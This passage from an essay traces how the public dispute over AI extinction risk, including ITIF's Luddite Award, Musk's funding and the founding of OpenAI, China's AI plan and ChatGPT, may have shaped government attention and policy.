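Critch and Krueger also mentioned research suggesting that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers did the same, officials would hear less concern than the researchers felt. People raising the alarm could also be partly to blame, since too many unreasonable warnings could have a "cry wolf" effect. A senator who remembered Musk's warning about "summoning the demon" might have found it easier to ignore Russell's warnings. Critch and Krueger presented these effects as possibilities and did not show that they had occurred.

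### The Luddite Award

The clearest early case of a Washington policy body entering the dispute was a panel held in the summer of 2015 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological innovation. The speakers included Russell; Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligence safe; and ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) describes a fairly friendly discussion. The speakers' estimates of when superhuman AI would arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years away, but they generally agreed that researchers should work on preventing unintended consequences. Atkinson agreed that this work should start now, but he worried that "doomsday scenarios" might dry up research money or cause a backlash.

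The tone had changed by December, when ITIF nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machinery in the early nineteenth century. The other nine nominees included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", a group fighting genetically improved food, and states that had banned red light cameras. ITIF (2015) wrote that modern Luddites no longer needed sledgehammers because they had "bad ideas", which they were trying to sell to policymakers and the public.

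In January 2016, AI alarmists won the annual Luddite Award from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which described them as "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries who stirred fear and hysteria". They received 27% of the vote, more than any of the nine other nominees, but the open online poll is weak evidence of public opinion. ITIF argued that alarmism distracted people from AI's benefits and that panic could discourage public and private investment. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that science-fiction scenarios spooked policymakers. He also conceded that neither Elon Musk nor Stephen Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk.

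Three days after the nominations came out, Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that the aim of safety research was to let AI research continue. They pointed out that investment in AI had grown during two years of public warnings, so the collapse in funding that ITIF feared wasn't happening. They had a good case. Gizmodo traced the nomination to a January 2015 letter from the Future of Life Institute, whose president was the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. If that is right, the supposed alarmists included LeCun and Etzioni, who had both signed the letter.

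ITIF's reasons don't quite fit the theory of delay. It feared that governments would act, or stop funding research, because they believed the wrong experts. It never said that governments should wait because experts were divided. Its position is closer to that of Baum's professor protecting a field's grants than to that of the cigarette companies in 1953.

ITIF's later work fits this view better. Atkinson (2016), in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths*, told policymakers to address AI's risks "if and when they arise". He quoted the roboticist Brooks on how people overestimate machines and thanked him for his input. In December 2017 ITIF's vice president, Daniel Castro, told a Senate subcommittee that for the foreseeable future human-level AI would exist only in Hollywood scripts. His testimony, *Digital Decision-Making* (Castro 2017), cited Atkinson's report and advised against holding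 back progress over "speculative concerns". A roboticist's doubts had therefore helped to inform a report used to support advice to senators not to act early, but no senator is known to have dropped a proposal because of it. Extinction was also a small part of what Castro and Atkinson wanted to dismiss, and both spent more time on lost jobs and bias.

ITIF's funding is a reason for suspicion, but it proves little. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a critical article from February 2016, said that a few technology companies provided most of ITIF's money and suggested that the award might be meant to please them. It added that the awards had attracted little attention. ITIF's *Our Supporters* page now lists Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but also Anthropic and Musk's company SpaceX. Because the list is current, it can't be used to establish who funded ITIF in 2016.

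### How well the comparisons hold up

Tobacco companies denied a harm that doctors had measured, and fossil-fuel companies disputed a risk that *Existential Change* (Beard and Kemp, 2024) calls one of the most empirically well studied. But nobody had measured the chance that a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, because no such machine existed. An official who said in 2016 that the evidence was thin was right, but doing nothing could still have been a mistake.

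Casper and colleagues try to show the resemblance with a quiz. They give readers three anonymous quotations saying that the evidence doesn't yet justify action, and ask which came from the tobacco debate, which from a climate sceptic in 1990 and which from a 2024 letter about AI. The quotations are hard to tell apart. But people would say much the same about a danger that turned out to be imaginary, so the arguments' similar form doesn't show that they are equally bad. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one group.

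The best-known sceptics also seem to have meant what they said. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicity campaigns cast doubt on it. There is no sign of a similar gap between what LeCun thought and said. By his own account, he argued the same way at the private dinner with Musk in 2014. Ng made much the same argument at Baidu and after leaving it. Brooks complained that mistaken predictions make people afraid of things that aren't going to happen. All three worked for or had founded technology companies, so they had interests at stake, but many researchers with much less to gain shared their opinions. Money can also influence a field without anyone being insincere. A 2020 study that Casper and colleagues cite found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their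 money.

Opposition to regulation can lead people to doubt warnings even when no company encourages them to. Oreskes and Conway (2022), in *From Anti-Government to Anti-Science*, trace American conservatives' distrust of science to their dislike of government regulation of markets. People at ITIF may likewise have distrusted the warnings because they distrusted how governments might respond.

I would expect an organised campaign to leave traces such as advertisements, front groups or large payments to friendly scientists. Baum found no advertising campaigns or other major spending on superintelligence scepticism in 2018, and the ITIF award is the nearest thing to a campaign before 2019. This isn't conclusive, because the public learned what tobacco companies had known only decades later, when lawsuits forced the release of their internal papers. But there was also very little to campaign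 against, as Gates's remark about the lack of concrete proposals suggests. The people who wanted more research were also those worried about the risk, whereas in the tobacco dispute it was the industry that wanted it.

The case of recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genes from different organisms, gives more support to the delay view. In July 1974, prominent molecular biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments that might create dangerous microbes. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules matched to the risk of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year.

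Those biologists had not measured any harm either, so the guidelines show that governments can act on a hypothetical danger. That makes the AI researchers' failure to agree look like an important difference, but there were others. Berg's colleagues could name the experiments that worried them, only a small number of laboratories could do them, and one public agency funded much of the American work and could make its rules a condition of the money. The biotechnology industry barely existed. The biologists also did not fully agree. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, argued at Asilomar for ending the pause without new restrictions. Even with most experts behind the rules, Congress passed none of the several bills it considered to regulate the research.

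### What officials should have written

If expert disagreement caused delay, official documents should cite it as a reason not to act. The best evidence would be a document that names a proposed measure and gives disagreement among experts as a reason for rejecting or postponing it, especially if the same government acted once the experts had moved closer together. A general remark that opinions differ isn't enough, because civil servants write that about most policy issues.

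Two similar explanations are easy to confuse with this one. An official might have waited because most experts agreed that dangerous AI was far off, as Etzioni claimed his survey showed, or because no one had yet seen the harm, whatever the experts thought.

A Californian case from 2024 shows how hard it can be to separate expert disagreement from missing evidence as a reason to wait. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Hinton and Bengio had supported it, while LeCun and Ng had opposed it. Casper and colleagues report that Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harms, and that his veto message said policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Neither quoted passage mentions a split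 among experts, though the split may have made the complaint about evidence easier to defend. The following year *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned, argued that evidence should include simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as well as observed harms, a standard by which California had more evidence than the letter implied.

The White House report of October 2016 is the first document to check for the years before ChatGPT. It followed two years of public argument that could be cited as a reason to wait.

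## The view that the dispute brought AI risk to governments' notice

Before 2014, superintelligence interested mainly some philosophers, a few computer scientists and many people who debated it online. People who think the dispute helped say that it ended this obscurity, and that officials had to hear of the risk before they could even postpone a decision about it. The press covers fights between famous people, and with enough coverage a strange idea becomes familiar. Donors then pay organisations to study it, and those organisations have proposals ready when a policy window opens.

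### A fight draws a crowd

According to Schattschneider, whoever is losing a private dispute should bring in the public. Musk was unusual in that position because he was rich and could get a governor's attention. But he couldn't stop Google or Facebook from building AI, and arguing with Zuckerberg over dinner in 2014 had changed nothing. In July 2017 he appealed to the governors. Zuckerberg chose to answer, which gave reporters a quarrel between two billionaires to write about and helped spread a warning he thought irresponsible.

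Two of Musk's tweets, which Metz reproduced in June 2018, roughly indicate how much attention a public fight adds. His 2014 tweet recommending Bostrom's book had about 3,100 likes, while his 2017 tweet calling Zuckerberg's understanding of AI "limited" had 36,000. Musk had many more followers by 2017, so the fight doesn't account for the whole difference, and people who liked the second tweet didn't necessarily go on to read about AI safety.

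The dispute had already reached some unlikely participants by 2016, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for comments on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints parts of the replies. The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed "hypothetical fears of rogue AI", and the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and "high-school debate clubs". But a respondent from Boeing wrote that human-level AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

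The AI association AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom described it, but it also asked for public money to create a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". So even a sceptical reply could strengthen the case for safety research. MIRI chose these extracts from the replies because they were about safety, so they don't show how much of the whole consultation was about it.

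In 2018 Allan Dafoe, who directed a programme on AI governance at Oxford, told Metz that people could now discuss AI's risks "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". Dafoe was well placed to notice the change, though his work also depended on people taking the subject seriously. Famous people's warnings were only one possible cause. Three earlier events could also have made it easier to speak about unintended consequences. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, a decade sooner than leading researchers had expected. In April 2018 members of Congress questioned Zuckerberg for two days about privacy and misinformation. More than 4,000 Google employees also signed a petition against an AI contract with the Pentagon.

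### What the money paid for

In January 2015, days after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter on AI research, Musk gave the institute $10 million for a research programme. CSER (2015) announced that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) lists coverage of the gift by eight outlets, including Wired and the Christian Science Monitor.

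Nearly 300 teams applied. In July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Three projects tried to make machines learn what people want by observing human behavior. Others worked on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, on the economic effects of AI and on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. One grant went to Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, to study how a system can detect a situation it can't handle. About $4 million remained for later work.

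Policy got a smaller but substantial share. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that $1.5 million, about a fifth of the first round, was for a centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, and $136,000 was for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes a plan to award about $6 million in the first round. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000 to Musk's contribution.

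It is less clear that the quarrel produced this money. Musk gave a different reason at the time: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He was responding to a letter that LeCun and Etzioni had also signed. The gift therefore followed a rare moment of agreement and came two and a half years before his public row with Zuckerberg. Open Philanthropy also had its own reasons. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good, and some of the movement's members had worried about AI before Musk tweeted about it.

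Larger grants followed over the next eight years.

| Year | Recipient | Sum | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | £10 million | Leverhulme Trust |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell | About $5.5 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million | Open Philanthropy |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million | Open Philanthropy |
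| 2023 | RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government | $10.5 million | Open Philanthropy |

The sums for OpenAI and RAND come from Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), an essay very critical of the grantmakers. In 2021 Open Philanthropy also announced a fellowship that paid for people with technical knowledge to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, started in 2022, later ran a similar one.

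By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, people in Washington and at several universities were employed to think about advanced AI and policy, whereas very few had been in 2014. But the largest grant in the table went to a Georgetown centre that wrote much more about China, computer chips and national security than about extinction, and the second largest went to a company-sized AI laboratory. Neither sum is therefore a good measure of how many proposals about existential risk had already been prepared.

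The early proposals were also modest. In 2016 Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, founded at Oxford in 2005, offered the White House four "shovel ready" research topics: supervising a learning system when people can't check all its work, keeping it from resisting interruption, stopping it from exploiting loopholes in its goals, and inferring what people want when they don't behave rationally. None was a rule that companies would have to obey, which fits Gates's complaint that year that he hadn't seen a concrete proposal for regulation.

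The Niskanen Center argued for government to leave the matter alone, citing OpenAI, then a few months old, as a sign that "leading technology entrepreneurs are ahead of the curve" on the serious questions about advanced AI.

### OpenAI as a side effect

Musk, Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. If fear of AI led them to do it, the warnings may have brought the danger closer as well as drawing attention to it. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he accused Altman of abandoning the non-profit mission for money, made many of the founders' emails public.

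On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a laboratory whose mission would be to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement".

The same June email, reproduced in Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, mentions a "regulation letter". Altman suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was going, partly because he suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. He also offered to leave Musk off the list of signatories. Musk replied, "Agree on all." At least for a while, two of the people most worried about AI put launching their own laboratory ahead of a public call for rules.

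Fear of AI and fear of Google are hard to separate in these emails. In November Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI (2025), in its answer to the suit, agrees that he pledged that much. In January 2016 a correspondent warned him that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Sutskever answered that the laboratory could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. In February Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be really bad news.

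Musk's motives sound simpler in his later testimony. In April 2026 he told the court that OpenAI wouldn't exist if Google's co-founder Larry Page hadn't called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI that might be sentient. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he described the non-profit structure as a way to make AI safe and keep companies like Google from controlling it alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found some support for this in pre-trial evidence that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, did not dispute that AI might be dangerous. He argued that Musk wanted to profit from it at least as much as OpenAI did, and had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts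 himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

The court never settled who was right. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported in May that an advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted its verdict. Musk said he would appeal. The emails are better evidence than the testimony because their writers weren't yet suing one another, though those recruiting Musk also had reason to write what he wanted to read. The emails suggest that the founders' concern about safety and their wish to beat Google were both real, and the founders seem to have seen the two as much the same aim.

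Landau-Taylor thinks the whole history follows this pattern. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met its founder at an event held by the institute now called MIRI. Musk and Sutskever signed the 2015 open letter and helped to found OpenAI within the year. In 2021 a group left OpenAI over safety and founded Anthropic, which became another leading competitor. From 2015 to 2022, effective altruist conferences gave the laboratories a place to recruit. Landau-Taylor says he asked two leaders of the movement in 2013 whether raising the alarm might inspire people to build what the movement feared. Both thought it plausible, and neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. He expects the same mistake with governments, because officials who come to believe that superintelligence is possible and enormously powerful will want to build it for the military.

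Musk now accepts part of this. In *The Economist*'s July 2026 interview, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said that creating OpenAI, from which Anthropic then split, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI", which he hadn't intended. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) treats this as an admission of failure, but it also flatters him somewhat, because it makes him responsible for both companies his own AI business was trying to catch.

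It is much harder to say how much faster AI arrived. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and Facebook had its own laboratory, so neither company needed OpenAI to start. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. DeepMind was founded in 2010, before the public dispute, so it is evidence about earlier and quieter advocacy. Landau-Taylor shows that people worried about AI helped to found and staff the laboratories, but not what Google would have done without them. It might have moved more slowly or kept its results to itself.

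If he is right, though, the dispute did more to bring AI risk to governments' notice than its defenders usually claim. Officials paid much more attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Even if they responded to the product and ignored the warnings, the warnings may have helped bring about ChatGPT itself. That would not have given governments the extra time that some people wanted.

### Notice without public concern

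Schattschneider expected the outcome of a conflict to change as more people joined it. The dispute over AI risk may have spread no further than journalists, donors and officials. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that years of warnings about extinction have not led the public to demand anything.

The search data run from August 2021 to September 2025. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the summit. They rose only in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

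Those lines look flatter than they should because Google scales every term on a chart to the highest peak, and searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in 2025. Few people who read about Hinton's warnings would have typed "AI extinction" anyway. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative but limited. They also report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, a share that has held steady. But in a June 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment.

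In the message test, 1,063 people in the United States answered an online survey on 20 and 21 October 2025. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

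Because this method forces people to choose, it shows that messages about extinction are less persuasive than messages about jobs, but it can't show that they persuade nobody. Each theme was also represented by only three messages. One odd message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written message about extinction could have done the same for that theme. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the results it ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

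The authors are campaigners who work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They want a public movement for regulation built around jobs and children. But they also say the early warnings moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that those warnings fail with everyone else. The test took place more than two years after the 2023 letters, so it is weak evidence of what people thought in the week the letters came out.

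Even if their results are correct, they don't rule out an influence on policy. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. If the dispute influenced governments, it probably did so by reaching officials directly, since a minister can read Hinton in the newspaper whether or not voters do. Such influence can be quick, but politicians who then lose interest have few voters to answer to.

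### What officials should have cited

If the dispute brought AI risk to governments' notice, some officials should have named its participants when explaining their own actions. Musk said in 2023 that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Barack Obama to encourage AI regulation. Fortune (2023) notes that the two had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015. At the trial, Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said the meeting was about AI safety.

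Obama came fairly close to confirming this view in a 2016 interview with *Wired*, quoted by MIRI. He said that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" who worried about superintelligent machines, and that there was "some prudence" in looking for signs that general intelligence was on the way. He didn't say when he had spoken to Musk or what Musk had asked for. He concluded that there was plenty of time, suggesting that if such signs appeared over the next several decades, our children or grandchildren would be able to see it coming and figure it out.

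A mention in an interview is therefore weak evidence of influence on policy. Stronger evidence would be a government adopting a measure that one of the newly funded organisations had drafted before ChatGPT, or assigning the drafting to someone trained through their grants and fellowships. The advisers to the British summit are an obvious group to check. If officials in 2023 took their measures from existing security law, or from the companies they meant to regulate, the money raised since 2015 had achieved much less than its donors hoped.

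## The view that events and interests mattered more than the dispute

Days after AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go player Lee Sedol in March 2016, the country's president, Park Geun-hye, announced plans to invest roughly $860 million in its AI industry by 2020. She said Koreans were "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI in time from the "AlphaGo shock", according to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. Fourteen months earlier, the open letter on AI safety had brought in $10 million from Musk.

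People who think the dispute changed little rely on contrasts like this one. They argue that governments act on AI in response to events they can't ignore, and then do whatever serves growth or national security. In this view, officials may quote a famous scientist, but they would have made much the same decisions if Musk and Zuckerberg had never argued. Park's announcement fits this view well, since the money was for building AI, not making it safe.

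### China's plan of 2017

China's response to AlphaGo was slower and much larger. More than 280 million people there watched the match live, and two government insiders called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, according to *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020). In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then the world's best player, at a tournament in China. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, released a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $147 billion).

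China's State Council had finished its AI plan on 8 July, a week before Musk urged American governors to regulate AI, so his exchange with Zuckerberg that month can't have influenced it. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the drafters call AI "a new focus of international competition" and a new engine of economic development, and hope it will help with an ageing population and social stability. In one paragraph on risks, they list lost jobs, privacy, and problems for law and international relations, but not extinction, and call for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. They still set a target of having ways to assess and control AI's safety by 2025, which suggests that a government can take up safety as part of a plan for growth.

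AlphaGo probably explains less of China's AI policy than the Sputnik story suggests. Quartz, citing the *New York Times*, reported that two unnamed professors who had advised the government said the Go defeats played a role. They may be the same people as the "insiders", in which case the story rests on very few witnesses. China also already had AI policies. Guidelines from 2015 called for investment in AI research. A five-year plan named AI as one of six critical areas for emerging industries, and although it was published in the same month as Lee's match, officials must have drafted most of it before the match.

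Government departments had their own reasons to want an AI plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), Creemers, Triolo and colleagues trace the plan to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and linked AI to almost every other science programme it had. Creemers compares the plan to a wish list for Santa, with some phrases included only to "soothe ruffled feathers" in the bureaucracy. The ministry would have found AlphaGo useful, but it would have wanted a plan anyway.

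### The race with China in American politics

American news coverage also shifted from presenting AI as a threat towards presenting it as a competition. For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles published by American news sources between 2012 and 2020 for four ways of presenting AI. Their "Killer Robots" frame, whose search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity", peaked in 2015 as a share of articles about AI. It was then almost as common as the "Competition" frame, which presents AI as a race or battle. By 2020 it was the rarest of the four, with 96 occurrences against 728 for Competition. Articles using the Killer Robots frame mentioned Musk more than anyone else, while those using the Competition frame mentioned Donald Trump most.

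These counts are a rough guide. The Killer Robots frame mainly concerns autonomous weapons, and a campaign to ban them was active in 2015, so the frame's decline doesn't cleanly measure interest in extinction. The Competition frame includes competition between companies. About 30% of its occurrences came from three press release services, which suggests that businesses liked the language of a race at least as much as reporters did. More than 95% of the articles about AI used none of the four frames.

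Congress was also paying more attention to AI. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the Congress of 2019–2020 mentioned AI in bills and reports more than three times as often as the one before it, and 173 pieces of legislation dealt with AI or contained language about it. The increase came after the best-known quarrels and before ChatGPT. No event on the scale of AlphaGo's victory obviously explains it, which counts slightly against the view that only sudden events matter. Competition with China is a more plausible cause. In Schiff's data, the share of congressional tweets about AI that concerned international competition rose from about zero to about 25% between 2017 and 2019.

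### Whether the public moved Congress

To test whether public attention to AI predicted attention in Congress, Schiff used keyword lists to sort tweets and *New York Times* articles from 2017 to 2019 into three frames. Words such as "invest" and "productivity" marked the innovation frame, about AI's economic promise. "Privacy", "bias" and "safe" marked the ethics frame, and "China" and "arms race" marked the competition frame. A message could count under several frames or none.

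To test whether the public's interest in AI affected that of Congress, Schiff mostly used changes from one week to the next rather than totals. Both totals might grow over three years, and any two things that grow will look related. Schiff asked whether the public's tweets improved a prediction made from Congress's own past pattern. A model can show that the public's attention came first only if it uses the public's tweets from earlier weeks to make the prediction.

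| Frame | Public tweets | Congressional tweets | *New York Times* articles | Extra congressional tweets in a busy week for the public | Probability of so strong a link by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 4,895,518 | 1,477 | 5,773 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 925,642 | 417 | 5,170 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 242,804 | 413 | 3,921 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 189,640 | 187 | 3,957 | 4% | 0.733 |

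A "busy week" is one in which the public tweeted one standard deviation more than usual. Only the first two rows have a probability in the last column below 0.05, the conventional threshold among researchers. The 22% increase is about one and a half extra tweets a week from all of Congress.

The evidence that public attention to AI rose before congressional attention is weaker than it first appears. The percentages in the table compare tweets from the same week, and when Schiff used only earlier weeks as predictors, the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. A separate model, which let the public, Congress and the newspaper influence one another over time, attributed 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to the public and 4–5% to the newspaper. Schiff also points out that weeks when Congress tweeted more about AI had only 2% more public tweets. But that link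 was just as unlikely to be due to chance, and percentages swing more easily for Congress, which posts about seven AI tweets a week, than for the public, which posts 31,000.

The study doesn't show that Congress ignored ethics. The estimate for ethics was 13%, which is hard to distinguish from the 20% for innovation because there were so few congressional tweets. Ethics also rose from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, overtaking innovation. The people tweeting about AI don't seem to have caused that rise. Experts might have, through hearings or private briefings, but Schiff didn't measure them as a separate group.

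Schiff had no separate frame for extinction, which is the study's biggest gap for the dispute over that risk. Musk's phrase "existential threat" would count as ethics, along with complaints about privacy and even mentions of unemployment. Hawking's warning that AI "could spell the end of the human race" contains none of the keywords, so it would not count toward any frame. The data also stop in 2019, and people who tweet about AI are probably younger, better educated and more often male than the public at large. Schiff left sudden events out of the models, so the study can't compare the effect of an event like AlphaGo with the effect of public attention.

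Talk of competition grew in Congress without any detectable push from the public, which partly fits the view that interests mattered more than the dispute. Schiff's review of 63 federal documents also found that officials cited mostly economic and geopolitical events. But Schiff's dissertation on the same early years, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), concluded that experts still mainly drove the agenda, so the public's lack of influence doesn't show that experts had little influence too.

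### ChatGPT and the people who explained it

The release of ChatGPT is the best evidence that events matter. It had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's parliament and Switzerland's Federal Assembly, and reports a steep rise in talk about AI in all four after the release. A change in expert opinion can't easily explain the rise, since the median estimate of the danger in surveys of AI researchers was the same in 2023 as in 2016.

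National interests are visible in the same debates. American politicians emphasised defence, Singaporean politicians linked AI to economic innovation and worker training, and the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Companies also had interests in the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI chose when to release it and let anyone try it free. *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) argues that the popularity of such products further concentrated power in the largest technology companies.

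One objection to this view is that an event's effect on policy depends on how people interpret it. AlphaGo's victory surprised leading researchers. South Korea's President Park took it as a reason to build more such machines, though she could have taken it as a warning about machines outthinking people. Seven years later, after another surprising product, Britain held a summit on AI safety. If surprise alone determined policy, the two governments' responses should have looked more alike.

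Chatbots were not inherently a safety issue, and many of the first people who had to deal with them saw them as a different kind of problem. According to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023), schools rushed to stop students from cheating with chatbots, and employers rewrote their rules to keep staff from entering confidential data. Writers could have made chatbots mainly a copyright issue.

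People's jobs affected how they reacted to ChatGPT. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from its first two months. Users with programming and mathematical skills tended to join the discussion early and to like ChatGPT, while people who wrote for a living joined later and were more sceptical. The discussion grew more critical mainly because sceptics joined, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

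Officials could interpret AI in other ways too. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) found that EU policy documents and media articles emphasized cybersecurity, unequal access to computing power, and education. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that work accounted for 18% of speech about AI in 2023 and 34% in 2026. Politicians could evidently have treated AI as a jobs issue from the start, and they increasingly did.

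Somebody had to persuade governments in 2023 that ChatGPT pointed to a danger from more powerful systems. Hinton, Bengio and the organisers of that year's open letters tried to do this with arguments that the dispute had made familiar. There is some evidence that presentation matters to politicians. Schiff's dissertation describes an experiment in which persuasive stories about AI influenced American state legislators as much as technical information did. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary findings that professors seem to have led the debate in Sweden while politicians stayed fairly quiet, but it studied newspaper opinion pieces, which professors often write.

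I find this reply convincing about what governments did, but less so about when they did it. The warnings had been available since 2014, but legislatures started talking about AI much more only after ChatGPT. The reply also doesn't show that the long public quarrel was necessary. A few respected scientists, or the companies themselves, might have given ministers the same interpretation in 2023 without the quarrel.

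### What the timing should look like

If events and interests mattered most, government activity should have risen after AlphaGo's victory, China's 2017 plan and ChatGPT's release, but changed little after the open letter of January 2015 or Musk's speech to the governors. Officials should have acted at these times whether or not experts agreed, and chosen measures that help industry or defence, such as research funding and training for skilled workers. A costly rule aimed at machines escaping human control would count against this view, unless officials also had a commercial or military reason for it.

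Events since then fit the prediction fairly well. Bracy's *AI risks are here* describes how some governments turned against regulation in 2025, then began paying attention again to concrete risks, particularly in cybersecurity.

The spring of 2023 is harder to use as a test because OpenAI released GPT-4, the pause letter came out and Hinton left Google within about seven weeks. A government that acted in June could have been responding to any of these events. Explaining its decision requires evidence of whom its officials met and what they had already begun drafting, as well as the dates.

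## The view that the dispute drew attention to the wrong risks

In May 2016 ProPublica reported on software that American judges used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The software wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo cited the finding that October in a *Nature* article, *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from systems already used in courts and hospitals, and that there was no agreed way to measure those systems' long-term effects on people. In the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Crawford more bluntly called the warnings of Musk and Bostrom "hand-wringing" that had attracted millions of dollars.

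By 2023 many more people were arguing that a quarrel between billionaires and eminent scientists about extinction took up attention, money and officials' time that people harmed by existing systems needed. They also argued that it made AI companies look like the natural advisers, since the people building a superintelligent machine would presumably know most about controlling it. Most of these critics think extinction is far-fetched, but someone who gave it a small chance could still agree that people already being harmed by AI, such as some defendants in court, should come first.

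### Where the critics differ

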